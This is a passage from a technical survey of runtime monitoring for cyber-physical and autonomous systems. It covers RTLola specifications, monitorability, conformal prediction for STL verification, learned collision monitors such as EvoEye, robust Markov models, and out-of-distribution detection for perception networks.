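4. When 7 arrives, 5 leaves the window and 6 becomes the minimum.

The stored values always run from smallest to largest, so the minimum is the first one. Each value enters and leaves the list only once, so the average work per sample does not grow with the length of the window. For robustness bounds, the monitor keeps one list for the lower bound and another for the upper.

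Deshmukh and colleagues used the algorithm to stop simulations of car models and student exercises as soon as the verdict was certain. This saved 10–20% of the simulation time in most of their experiments. These results support using the algorithm in testing, but they do not show how well it protects a moving vehicle.

### Requirements that no finite trace can settle

Every formula so far has a deadline, so the monitor can decide whether it holds once the data are complete. Some requirements without deadlines can never be decided, such as "the drone returns to base infinitely often". *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) explains that no finite trace can confirm or refute a requirement of this form, because after any trace the drone might never return again or might keep returning forever. Robustness does not help. Deshmukh and colleagues show that its value for such a formula depends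 only on the latest sample, so it would change sign every time the drone left its base or came back.

Bollig defines a requirement as monitorable if, after every finite trace, some continuation could still lead to a permanent verdict of true or false. The table applies this definition to five requirements without deadlines, where p and q are conditions the monitor can observe.

| Requirement | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? | Monitorable? |
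|---|---|---|---|
| p always holds | No | Yes | Yes |
| p eventually holds | Yes | No | Yes |
| p holds until q does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p holds infinitely often | No | No | No |
| From some moment on, p always holds | No | No | No |

A requirement of the form "p until q" can stay undecided for a long time while a final verdict remains possible. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) considers a trace in which p has held at every step and q has not yet occurred. If q holds at the next step, the requirement is permanently true, and if neither p nor q holds, it is permanently false.

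Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict remains possible, so the verdict may never arrive. A verdict can also become impossible during operation. One example is the requirement "the drone is at base at the second time step, or it returns infinitely often". If the drone is at base at the second step, the monitor returns "true". Otherwise, no later observation can determine whether the requirement holds, and Bollig notes that researchers call such a trace "ugly". *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) describes monitors that detect when a verdict is no longer possible and inform the user.

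The practical remedy is usually a time limit, and the tool by Thomsen and colleagues accepts only formulas that have one. In *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries*, Finkbeiner, Hirschler and colleagues (2026) set one for a drone that must regularly approach a mobile phone mast to transmit its data. They replace "infinitely often" with a requirement that the drone spend two uninterrupted minutes within 700 m of a mast at least once every four minutes. In tests on artificial flight paths, the monitor reported a violation when the drone failed to circle one of the masts.

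A time limit helps only if the monitor can measure elapsed time. Bollig describes a system that either reports an error before time 1 or sends nothing until time 100. If no message has arrived by time 1, no error has occurred. A monitor that changes state only when a message arrives cannot detect this, so it needs its own clock.

### Calculating with streams in RTLola

RTLola is a monitoring language in which engineers can set a calculation to run either when data arrives or at times set by a clock. Its specifications consist of streams, which are sequences of values over time. Input streams carry sensor readings, output streams carry values calculated from them, and a trigger raises an alarm when its condition becomes true.

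Baumeister, Bhaduri and colleagues, in *Tiny Drone, Tiny Resources*, ran RTLola monitors on the Crazyflie, a drone that weighs 29 g. One of them raises an alarm if the distance to the next waypoint has grown for five seconds. With a single fixed waypoint, the specification shortens to this:

```
import math
input x : Float32
input y : Float32
constant wx : Float32 := 2.0
constant wy : Float32 := 1.0
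output dist := sqrt((x - wx)**2.0 + (y - wy)**2.0)
output growing := dist > dist.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: dist)
trigger @2Hz growing.aggregate(over: 5s, using: forall) "Moving away"
```

The two inputs give the drone's position, and the constants give the waypoint's. The stream `dist` uses Pythagoras' theorem to calculate the distance to the waypoint from each new position. The stream `growing` compares each distance with the previous one, or with itself for the first sample. Twice a second, the trigger checks whether every comparison in the last five seconds was true.

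The word `forall` makes this monitor sensitive to noise. If position readings arrive ten times a second, the window holds about 50 comparisons, and one reading that wrongly places the drone closer to the waypoint suppresses the alarm for up to five seconds. A hovering drone does not trigger the alarm, because its distance to the waypoint does not grow. To catch this, the engineers need a second requirement with a deadline for reaching the waypoint.

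In STL, a basic condition depends on the signals at a single moment. RTLola can also count, sum and average values over time, and engineers can build new quantities from the results. For example, Finkbeiner and colleagues wrote a trigger that fires when more than three obstacles are within 100 m of a drone, using obstacle data from an external database. Such a database can respond late or not at all, so the specification has to define what happens in those cases. In a test with an online weather service, their monitor flagged slow responses and kept running when the connection failed.

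Before generating a monitor, RTLola analyses which streams depend on which others. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that this analysis determines the order of the calculations, here `dist` before `growing`. It also rejects circular definitions, such as defining `a` as `b + 1` and `b` as `a`. A stream may still refer to its own past values, which makes running totals possible. The analysis also shows how many past values the monitor must store, so engineers can check before a flight whether the monitor will fit into memory.

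### Who writes the requirements

Some requirements come from regulations, such as the 2 m minimum distance for automated lane keeping. Others have to be written with people who know the machine. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes how computer scientists worked with researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) to monitor its unmanned aircraft. The team specified hazardous situations and system failures in RTLola, checked the specification for consistency and translated it into a hardware monitor.

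These automatic checks find contradictions within a specification but cannot show whether it matches what its writers intended. The first example in the RTLola tutorial gives a stationary obstacle a latitude of 249.301, although latitudes end at 90 degrees. The compiler accepts the value because it is a valid number. The error is harmless in a teaching example, but in operation the drone could never come near such an obstacle, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. *Leveraging Static Analysis* (2023), which presents an editor for RTLola, describes writing correct specifications as crucial and difficult. It adds that people have to understand the specification of an autonomous aircraft before they can certify it. Even a specification that everyone understands covers only the hazards its writers thought of.

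Requirements also change after deployment. Hoxha and colleagues point out that different missions need different rules and that operators update them. Their monitor receives only camera images, so a neural network has to estimate quantities such as the distance to a pedestrian. To avoid retraining the network for every new rule, they train it once to estimate the robustness of a fixed set of building blocks, such as "the distance has been large enough for the last 20 steps". Operators can then form new rules by combining the blocks with "and" and "or".

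This works because taking a minimum or maximum does not enlarge errors. If the estimate for every block is within 1 m of the true value, so is the estimate for any combination of blocks formed this way, and subtracting 1 m gives a lower bound on the true robustness. Hoxha and colleagues use conformal prediction on recorded data to find the size of this error, so the lower bound holds only with a chosen probability. A rule about a quantity the network has not learned to estimate still requires new training.

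### Learning requirements from data

Software can also propose the requirements. It takes recorded trajectories that people have labelled as good or bad and searches for an STL formula that separates the two groups. In early versions, people chose the formula's structure and the software found its numerical values, whereas newer methods learn both.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, applied such a method to a simulated robot arm that must place a block in a basket without violating a constraint. They collected 2,000 trajectories of 20 time steps each and used 60% of them for training. The method learned the formula

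always[17,19] (99.86 < x < 147.14 and 59.64 < y < 89.97),

which misclassified 0.5% of the test trajectories. An engineer can see at once that the block must be inside a certain rectangle at the end. This is an advantage over a neural classifier, which gives no readable rule. The engineer can also see that the formula sets no condition for the first 17 steps, so it ignores the path the block took to the basket.

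In a second task, the robot had to place block A in the basket and then block B. The learned formula requires A to be inside a rectangle from step 24 to step 38 and does not mention B. It still misclassified only 2.2% of the test trajectories. Li and colleagues consider the formula sufficient because A's position alone separates successes from failures in their data. The formula would be dangerous as a safety requirement, because a robot that placed A correctly and dropped B on the floor would pass.

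The method also has a statistical guarantee, but it does not reveal the missing block. For each trajectory, the method outputs "good", "bad" or both, and the output includes the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The guarantee holds only if new trajectories come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the gripper wears out and starts dropping the second block, that assumption fails just when the monitor is needed. Li and colleagues note that there is no standard criterion for judging the quality of a learned formula.

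Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, try to make learned formulas more reliable when conditions change. They refine the formula with a small set of labelled trajectories from deployment and give more weight to older data that resemble those trajectories. Their guarantee assumes that the same trajectory would receive the same label before and after the change, and that the weights are exact. They have to estimate the weights, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

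The results also show that quite different formulas can fit the same data about equally well. For the task with one block, the refined formula accepts y values from 45.5 upwards, while the formula from a comparison method starts at 59.6. Both misclassify less than 2% of the deployment trajectories. On a set of ship data, one formula checks a signal at steps 25 and 26, and the other checks the same signal from step 55 to step 60. With error rates this similar, an engineer has little reason to choose one formula over the other. For the block task, the engineer can instead measure the position of the basket's edge and use that number in the formula.

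## Predicting a violation before it happens

A monitor that waits for every sample its formula needs often reports a violation too late, as the braking example showed. In predictive monitoring, a model forecasts the signals for the next few seconds, and the monitor evaluates the formula on the observed and forecast samples together. It raises an alarm unless the resulting robustness exceeds the likely error of the forecast.

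The model is usually a neural network trained on recorded runs. It predicts what this controller will do, whereas the 33 m rule does not depend on how the controller behaves. If the controller has always braked smoothly at 40 m, the network can forecast a safe stop for a car at 35 m that is already slowing down. This avoids some unnecessary alarms, but the forecast becomes less reliable whenever somebody changes the controller.

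A network can also forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, do this for an aircraft that steers along a centreline by camera and must stay within 5 m of it. Their monitor uses the pessimistic end of the range, so it raises an alarm if that end is 5.5 m, even when the most likely deviation is 3 m. However, the range can be too narrow because it comes from the same network as the forecast. Conformal prediction corrects for this by measuring how wrong the forecasts have been.

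### Split conformal prediction for an STL formula

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply conformal prediction to STL formulas. Their simpler method, which they call direct, works as follows:

1. Record many runs of the system and split them into training runs and calibration runs. Train the forecasting network on the training runs only.
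2. Choose a moment, such as 3 s after the start. For each calibration run, give the network the samples up to that moment and let it forecast the rest. Calculate the formula's robustness on the result.
3. Subtract the robustness of the run as it really continued. A positive difference means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Sort these differences from smallest to largest. With K calibration runs and an allowed error of δ, take the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, and call it C.
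5. In operation, make a forecast at the same moment and subtract C from its robustness. Raise an alarm unless the result is positive.

With 99 calibration runs and an allowed error of 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest error. Suppose C is 4 m and the network forecasts a minimum gap of 5 m. Subtracting C leaves 1 m, which is less than the required 2 m, so the monitor raises an alarm. It stays silent only if the forecast minimum is above 6 m.

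The proof ranks the new run and the 99 calibration runs by error. Because all 100 runs are of the same kind, the new run is equally likely to have any rank. Its error therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and in that case it is no larger than C. This argument works for any network and any distribution of runs, but a poor network has larger errors, which increase C and cause more alarms.

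The number of calibration runs limits how small the allowed error can be. If the position in step 4 is greater than K, no recorded error is large enough to serve as a bound. An allowed error of 5% requires at least 19 runs, 1% requires at least 99, and one in a million requires at least 999,999.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that must stay above a minimum altitude for the next 2 s. They used 5,680 calibration runs and an allowed error of 5%. The error stayed within C in 96 of 100 test runs, and the aircraft met the requirement in every run that the monitor had cleared. They also tested two neural controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane, using 200 calibration runs for each. The error stayed within C in 95 of 100 runs for each controller. In one run, the monitor cleared a car that then strayed too far from the centre of the lane, which is consistent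 with an allowed error of 5%.

The direct method gives one number for the whole formula, so an alarm does not indicate what will go wrong or when. Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which puts an error bound around the forecast state at each future time step and evaluates the formula on the worst states within those bounds. An engineer can then see, for example, that the gap could become too small in 1.5 s. The bounds must all hold at once, so the method divides the allowed error among the time steps. With 200 steps, each gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs and makes the bounds wide.

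In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) avoid splitting the 5%. They divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step and keep only the largest ratio from each run. Each run then contributes one number, as in the direct method, so the full 5% is available.

### What the guarantee covers

The 95% is an average over all runs of the kind used for calibration. Suppose 90% of runs take place on dry roads, where the error exceeds C 1% of the time, and 10% on wet roads, where it exceeds C 41% of the time. The average is 5%, so the guarantee holds even though C is unreliable on wet roads. The 95% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so an unlucky set of 99 can give a C that is too small.

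Even with the 95% guarantee, more than 5% of the runs the monitor clears could end in a violation. Among 1,000 runs, about 50 may have an error larger than C. If the monitor clears only 200 runs, all 50 could be among them, and a quarter of the cleared runs could end in a violation. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would satisfy the guarantee by never clearing an unsafe run.

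The guarantee also applies only to one forecast at one chosen moment. If a monitor makes a new forecast ten times a second, the probability of at least one excessive error during a run can be far above 5%. Engineers can instead calibrate on the largest error in each run, which extends the guarantee to the whole run but makes C much larger.

Hoxha and colleagues used their image-based monitor for past-time formulas to compare a guarantee for one random moment with a guarantee for a whole recording. They used 8.8 s recordings of real traffic from Waymo, but drew the traffic as small bird's-eye images instead of using camera frames. One formula required enough free space in front of the car, which held at practically every time step. The monitor certified 96.9% of the time steps as safe with a 90% guarantee for one random moment, but only 64.1% with a 90% guarantee for the whole recording. If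 it raised an alarm whenever it could not certify safety, it would raise false alarms about a third of the time.

Changes to the requirement are easier to handle. Lindemann and colleagues' network forecasts the system's states, so a new formula requires recalculating the errors but not retraining the network. Hoxha and colleagues used a simulated pedestrian crossing to compare two designs for monitors that must cover many formulas with one calibration. In the first, a network estimates the current distances in each image and the monitor stores them. In the second, a network directly estimates building blocks of the formulas, such as the smallest distance over the last 17 samples.

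Storing the distances gave an error bound about a third smaller than the other design's for a window of two samples, but four times as large for 17 samples, because the bound had to allow for the worst of 17 separate estimates. However, storing them makes it possible to evaluate any formula about the distances within the stored period, while the other design is limited to its building blocks.

### When operation differs from calibration

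The rank argument fails if the new run comes from a different distribution than the calibration runs. Changes in weather, traffic, tyres or the controller can all cause this distribution shift. An adaptive controller causes one by itself, because each update makes the recorded runs less representative of new ones.

Zhao and colleagues keep the guarantee by assuming a limit on the size of the shift. One of their measures of shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is 2%, an error larger than C can be at most 2 percentage points more likely in operation than in calibration. To keep the probability of such an error within 5% in operation, errors may therefore exceed C in only 3% of runs like the calibration runs. With 99 calibration runs, C is then the 97th smallest error instead of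 the 95th.

If the shift reaches 5%, the corrected C would have to hold on every run, and no finite number can guarantee that. With a shift this large, 5% of the runs could be of an entirely new type, about which the calibration runs contain no information. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to formulas that also describe relations in space, and it also needs a limit on the shift.

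Small physical changes can use up much or all of the allowed error. In a simplified aircraft example, Zhao and colleagues increased the standard deviation of random height variations from 3 to 3.5 feet and set the limit on the resulting shift in forecast errors at 14.2%. Their allowed error was 20%, so they could still correct the bound for the shift, and only the corrected bound reached the intended 80% coverage. With an allowed error of 5%, no corrected bound would have existed.

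Engineers also need a way to estimate the size of the shift. In a test with a simulated robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs under each set of conditions. But engineers with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on them directly. The method is more useful when they can bound the shift in another way, such as from the known tolerances of a part.

Weighted calibration uses knowledge of how conditions have changed. Suppose 10% of the calibration runs took place in rain but half of all trips now do. The engineers give each wet run nine times the weight of a dry one, so that both groups count equally. They then choose C by adding up weights instead of counting runs. If the weights are estimated, the guarantee is approximate, as it is with the learned formulas of Wang and colleagues. If no calibration run took place in snow, for example, no choice of weights can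 make C valid for snow.

A monitor can still help in conditions its guarantee does not cover. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) used conformal forecasts to filter a learned controller's throttle commands in an F-16 simulation. The hardest setting included sensor noise, delays, a different aerodynamic model and a sudden change in target speed. There, the controller met its speed requirement in 12 of 20 runs without a filter, in 15 with a simple limit on how fast the throttle could change, and in 19 with the conformal filter. They calibrated the filter under normal conditions with an allowed error of 30%, so the guarantee does not explain this result. The four-run difference between the conformal filter and the simple limit could also be chance.

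### Several possible futures

A single error bound is uninformative when the system could do several very different things. For example, a car at a crossroads may turn left, go straight on, or turn right, which would take it the wrong way down a one-way street. One interval covering all three has to range from a clear violation to satisfying the requirement by a comfortable margin. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) calculate a separate interval for each manoeuvre in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*.

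The method trains a diffusion model, the type of network that many image generators use, to produce many possible trajectories from the car's current state. A classifier sorts these by manoeuvre. For each group, the method takes the range containing the middle 90% of the robustness values and corrects it using calibration runs of the same manoeuvre. The guarantee therefore applies to each manoeuvre separately, so good forecasts for common manoeuvres cannot offset poor ones for a rare manoeuvre.

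In three of five test cases, the separate intervals together were about half as wide as a single interval. At the crossroads, they correctly showed that the right turn was the unsafe choice. In a fourth case, where all three manoeuvres were safe, they were 18% wider than the single interval. In the fifth, a robot rarely took two of its four routes, which left too few examples, so some intervals for those routes were infinitely wide. Each interval was meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. With the exact classifier, the intervals for individual manoeuvres did so between 86.2% and 99.7% of the time.

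Other road users complicate the calibration. When a pedestrian appears, Cairoli and colleagues add the pedestrian to the formula, use another generative model to simulate the pedestrian's possible movements, and recalibrate with those simulations. The new guarantee holds for real pedestrians only to the extent that they behave like the simulated ones.

### EvoEye: learning which situations end in a collision

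A network can also learn to recognise dangerous situations without a formula or a forecast trajectory. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) built such a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and tested it in the CARLA simulator. Many simulator tests give the driving system the exact positions of other vehicles, but here Apollo had to work them out from simulated sensor data, so the tests included its perception errors.

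The monitor reads the messages between Apollo's modules: detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path, and the control commands. A small network processes each type of message separately and then combines the results. It does this for the last five frames, which cover a quarter of a second, and outputs a risk between 0 and 1. During training, the correct output was 1 for every frame in the last 3 s before a collision and 0 for all other frames.

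Cheng and colleagues used two types of traffic situation. On a motorway, six other vehicles overtake, cut in and brake suddenly, and 20 parameters determine their positions, speeds and timing. At an intersection without traffic lights, five vehicles turn or cross in front of the car, and the situation has 10 parameters. The test set contained 75 motorway runs, of which 25 ended in a collision, and 132 intersection runs, of which 99 did.

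Cheng and colleagues compared EvoEye with two rules and another learned monitor. The first rule uses time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The second is the Mobileye model, which also gives the 33 m limit. The other learned monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses Apollo's messages and reconstructs them. It treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of danger. They chose each monitor's alarm threshold on separate data so that the monitor would flag about 5% of safe frames.

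In the table, recall is the share of frames in the 3 s before a collision for which the monitor raised an alarm. Precision is the share of alarm frames followed by a collision within 3 s.

| Monitor | Motorway recall | Motorway precision | Intersection recall | Intersection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 51.3% |
| Mobileye model | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 40.5% |
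| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 5.7% | 23.4% | 32.6% |
| EvoEye, first version | 48.9% | 21.7% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| EvoEye, after searching for blind spots | 56.4% | 24.8% | 75.0% | 68.5% |

The 5% here is a limit on false alarms, not on overly optimistic forecasts as in the conformal examples. EvoEye has no guarantee about the collisions it misses, and its recall was measured only in these two traffic situations.

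The first version raised an alarm before all 25 motorway collisions, with a median warning time of 4.2 s. At the intersection, it raised an alarm before 98 of 99 collisions, with a median of 2.8 s. The time-to-collision metric detected all 99 intersection collisions but gave a median warning of only 1.1 s. In the braking example, a warning of 1.15 s was too late for the car to stop.

These detection figures are less impressive because the reported precision per run implies that EvoEye also raised at least one alarm in 42 of the 50 motorway runs without a collision, and in 26 of the 33 at the intersection. A motorway run contains over 400 frames, so flagging even 5% of the safe frames produces around 20 false alarms per run. The median motorway warning of 4.2 s is longer than the 3 s that the labels cover, so at least half of the motorway warnings began in frames labelled safe. Some of these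 warnings may have been responses to early signs of a crash, and others may have been chance alarms like those in the safe runs.

With a stricter threshold, intended to flag 1% of safe frames, EvoEye raised alarms in only 4 of the 33 safe intersection runs but missed 35 of the 99 collisions. On the motorway it still raised alarms in 30 of the 50 safe runs. The method therefore separates dangerous from safe runs much better at the intersection than on the motorway.

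### How EvoEye searches for its blind spots

More training data should help, but most random traffic situations teach the monitor little. Searching for collisions isn't ideal either, because the monitor may already recognise the collisions that the search finds. Cheng and colleagues search for situations that the monitor gets wrong:

1. For every run so far, calculate the average difference between the monitor's risk and the correct answer of 0 or 1.
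2. Pick an earlier run at random and look at the runs with similar parameters. Add the average of their errors to the spread of their errors.
3. The larger this sum, the more likely the program is to choose the next situation from the same neighbourhood. Otherwise, it chooses one at random from all possible situations.
4. Simulate the new situation and add it to the training data. After every 20 new runs, retrain the monitor and recalculate all the errors.

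The spread matters because a neighbourhood where the monitor is right about one run and wrong about a similar one probably contains more mistakes. The random choices keep the search from concentrating on the problems it has already found.

Retraining the monitor on data from six hours of this search raised recall by 7.5 percentage points on the motorway and 10.2 at the intersection. Cheng and colleagues found that the retrained monitor detected 31.2% of the dangerous motorway frames that the first version had missed, and 47.9% of those at the intersection. With data from six hours of random simulation instead, it detected 13.5% and 38.8%, and with data from a search for collisions, 12.9% and 30.2%. On the full motorway test set, adding data from either alternative reduced recall.

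The same search did not help the autoencoder on the motorway, so a monitor also has to be able to learn from the new runs. Cheng and colleagues expected the combination of messages from all modules to be important, because disagreements between modules can cause dangerous situations. Combining the messages helped, but less than one might expect. A version that read only the detected obstacles had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 28.3% on the motorway and 62.0% at the intersection, compared with 30.1% and 67.8% for the full version.

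All the training and test runs came from the same two types of situation, and the search explores only the parameters its designers included. The search can find an unusual combination of speeds and gaps, but it will never generate a cyclist if the simulation contains only cars.

### When the monitor cannot see the true state

The F-16 monitor received the correct altitude, but monitors often have to estimate the quantity that matters from noisy or incomplete observations. For example, an aircraft approaching a runway may have a camera pointed at a vehicle on the ground. The monitor has to determine whether the vehicle is about to drive onto the runway, but the camera's output is sometimes wrong.

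A hidden Markov model describes such a system with a set of states, the probability of each transition between states, and the probability of each observation in each state. The next state depends only on the present one. Suppose the vehicle is parked at first. Each second, a parked vehicle has a 10% chance of starting to move towards the runway, and a moving vehicle keeps moving. The camera reports "moving" 80% of the time if the vehicle is moving and 20% of the time if it is parked.

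After one second, before the monitor uses the camera, the probability that the vehicle is moving is 10%. If the camera then reports "moving", Bayes' rule gives

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31.

One report of "moving" raises the probability to only 31%, because parked vehicles are much more common and the camera is often wrong about them. After another second and a second such report, the probability is 71%.

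The monitor then calculates the risk of a collision. Suppose a collision during the landing has a probability of 50% if the vehicle is moving and 5% if it is parked, since it may start moving. The risk is 0.31 × 50% + 0.69 × 5% = 19% after the first report and 37% after the second. This risk is specific to the observations from this landing, unlike the conformal guarantee, which is an average over runs. But it is correct only if the probabilities in the model are correct.

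### Learning a cautious Markov model

Engineers usually have to estimate these probabilities from data. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn an interval for each probability and calculate the highest risk that the intervals allow. If the probability that the vehicle starts moving lies between 5% and 20%, and the other figures stay the same, the highest risk is 27.5% after the first report and 44% after the second. With an alarm threshold of 40%, their monitor raises an alarm at the second report, but the monitor that assumes exactly 10% does not.

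The intervals shrink as data arrive. Suppose the interval from 5% to 20% is based on 100 observations of a parked vehicle, and the vehicle starts moving in 10 of the next 100. The method averages old and new evidence for each end:

- new lower end: (100 × 0.05 + 10) / 200 = 7.5%
- new upper end: (100 × 0.20 + 10) / 200 = 15%

If the new frequency falls outside the old interval, the method gives the older evidence less weight, so the interval adjusts faster.

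Intervals narrow quickly for common situations but stay wide for rare ones. The learning program therefore looks for sequences of observations whose lowest and highest possible risks are far apart. It simulates more runs from states that could have produced those observations, and stops when the average difference is small enough. This requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state and reveal the states that will be hidden in operation.

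Skurka and colleagues prove that the monitor never underestimates the risk if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, and that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as data grows without limit. Neither result guarantees that the intervals contain the true probabilities after a finite number of runs.

The tests covered a landing aircraft, two robots that must avoid each other, and the board game snakes and ladders. Skurka and colleagues compared each learned monitor with an ideal one that knows the true model. Even the ideal monitor makes mistakes, because different states can produce the same observations. On the smaller problems, the interval monitor raised only slightly more false alarms than the ideal one. It also missed no more dangerous cases than the ideal one at any alarm threshold, except in a version of snakes and ladders where the learning program did not receive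 all the relevant variables.

In one robot problem, an ordinary Markov model learned from the same amount of data underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, usually by a small amount. But in a problem designed to contain very rare situations, the Markov model sometimes gave a low risk when the true risk was high. The interval monitor overestimated the risk on this second problem because the data contained too few examples to narrow its intervals.

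A regression model and a conformal monitor, neither of which uses a Markov model, were less accurate. Skurka and colleagues point out that the conformal monitor was designed for systems without random behaviour, so the comparison is weak evidence about conformal methods in general.

The main obstacle is the number of states in the model. The successful tests used models with about 100 to 2,200 states. On a landing problem with 10,760 states, every method's results were far from the ideal monitor's, and on one with 21,520 states, the learning did not finish within 12 hours. Engineers also have to choose the states and specify which transitions are possible. For a car in traffic, the positions and speeds of a few other vehicles give far more than 20,000 combinations, so engineers would have to merge many of these combinations. The convergence proof no longer applies if the merged states leave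 out something that affects the risk.

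## Watching the learned component for unfamiliar inputs and unreliable outputs

If the network that measures the gap misses a pedestrian, the 33 m rule cannot protect that person, and a forecast based on the network's output will omit them too. Engineers therefore also build monitors that estimate whether a single learned component's output is wrong, whereas EvoEye predicts collisions from the messages of a whole driving system.

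Most monitors for learned components compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually compare scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen input on which the network fails gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input on which it succeeds. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores have 1. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a score with a good AUROC can still cause many false alarms at the threshold needed for safety.

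### Five signals and their scores

A monitor can measure how far an input lies from the training data. It usually compares features, the numbers a network computes from an image, instead of raw pixels. A classic score, which researchers have applied to neural networks since 2018, is the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x contains the features of the new image, μ contains their averages over the training data, and the matrix Σ describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose there are two independent features: brightness, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and sharpness, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. An image with a brightness of 140 and average sharpness has a distance of 40/20 = 2. An image with average brightness and a sharpness of 70 has a distance of 20/5 = 4, so it counts as more unusual even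 though it differs from the average by fewer units.

A nearest-neighbour score, introduced for this purpose in 2022, is the distance from a new image's features to, for example, the fifth closest of the stored training images' features. It also works when the training data form separate clusters, such as day and night images, whose overall average resembles neither. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tests the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score on a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The network failed in about 60% of its attempts. On familiar tasks, the Mahalanobis distance identified failures with a balanced accuracy of 64% and the nearest-neighbour score with 54%, where guessing gives 50%. On new tasks, the Mahalanobis distance reached 61% and the nearest-neighbour score 70%.

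Measuring reconstruction error requires a second network, an autoencoder like the one Cheng and colleagues compared with EvoEye. For images, the score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. An autoencoder trained only on dry roads should rebuild a snowy road badly. Researchers used this score in 2020 to anticipate misbehaviour in simulated cars. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. The autoencoder may therefore rebuild an image well even when the monitored network fails on it.

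Unlike the monitor in *Outside the Box*, some early activation monitors recorded only whether each hidden neuron was active, so four neurons might give the pattern 1011. They raised an alarm if the current pattern had not occurred during training. Such patterns take little memory but do not distinguish a barely active neuron from a strongly active one.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) keeps more of this information. Its monitor checks a network that detects road users in lidar scans. The detector's activations form 640 channels, each mapping one learned feature across the scene. For each channel, the monitor calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives 3,200 numbers per frame. A small trained network takes these numbers for the last few frames and outputs the probability that the detector has missed something.

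Uncertainty scores often come from the network's output. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum. Raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "street lamp" become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A baseline from 2017 uses 1 minus the highest probability, here 0.064, as its uncertainty score. But if a dog runs into the road, the network still has to divide 100% among pedestrian, cyclist and street lamp, and one of the three may get a high probability.

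Other methods run several networks, or one network several times with random neurons switched off, and measure how much the results differ. Estimates of 39, 40 and 41 m for the same gap suggest a stable answer, while estimates of 25, 40 and 55 m do not. Ferreira and colleagues judged in 2024 that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates were too slow for real-time use, and that approximations of them were either too slow or not reliable enough.

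Output confidence is especially unhelpful for detecting missed objects, because the network may produce no output for them. When Yatbaz and colleagues used low detector confidence to predict misses, they got an AUROC of 0.436, worse than chance. They suspect that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one detected object usually gets high confidence.

Disagreement between sensors or models can reveal an object that one of them missed. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) run several perception networks side by side in a vehicle. A voting program compares the networks' lists of objects and excludes any network whose list differs too much from the others. A separate monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data and can switch the vehicle to simpler perception software without machine learning. Aslam and colleagues tested both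 monitors on a vehicle but report only qualitative results. Voting fails when networks share a weakness. For example, if two out of three networks miss the same pedestrian, a majority vote excludes the network that detected the pedestrian.

### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

Distance, reconstruction error and many activation scores measure novelty. Researchers call an input that differs from the training data "out-of-distribution". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review methods for detecting such inputs and warn against equating "out-of-distribution" with "unsafe". A system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely and fail in a familiar one.

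A traffic sign detector for European cars may fail on a sign for several reasons. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the detector was designed for. A rare European sign lies within them, but the training data contain few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a third sign because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A novelty monitor may flag the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it is unlikely to flag the third if the training data contain many images of it.

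Novelty is also hard to measure. Hodge and colleagues note that an unfamiliar object can have the same shape or texture as a known one, so their features barely differ even though their meanings do. *Monitizer* (2024) compares monitors for a network that recognises handwritten digits. The monitors' ranking depended on whether the unfamiliar images contained noise, higher contrast, inverted colours, rotated digits or characters from another dataset. Tuning a monitor for one of these types of image made it worse at detecting others.

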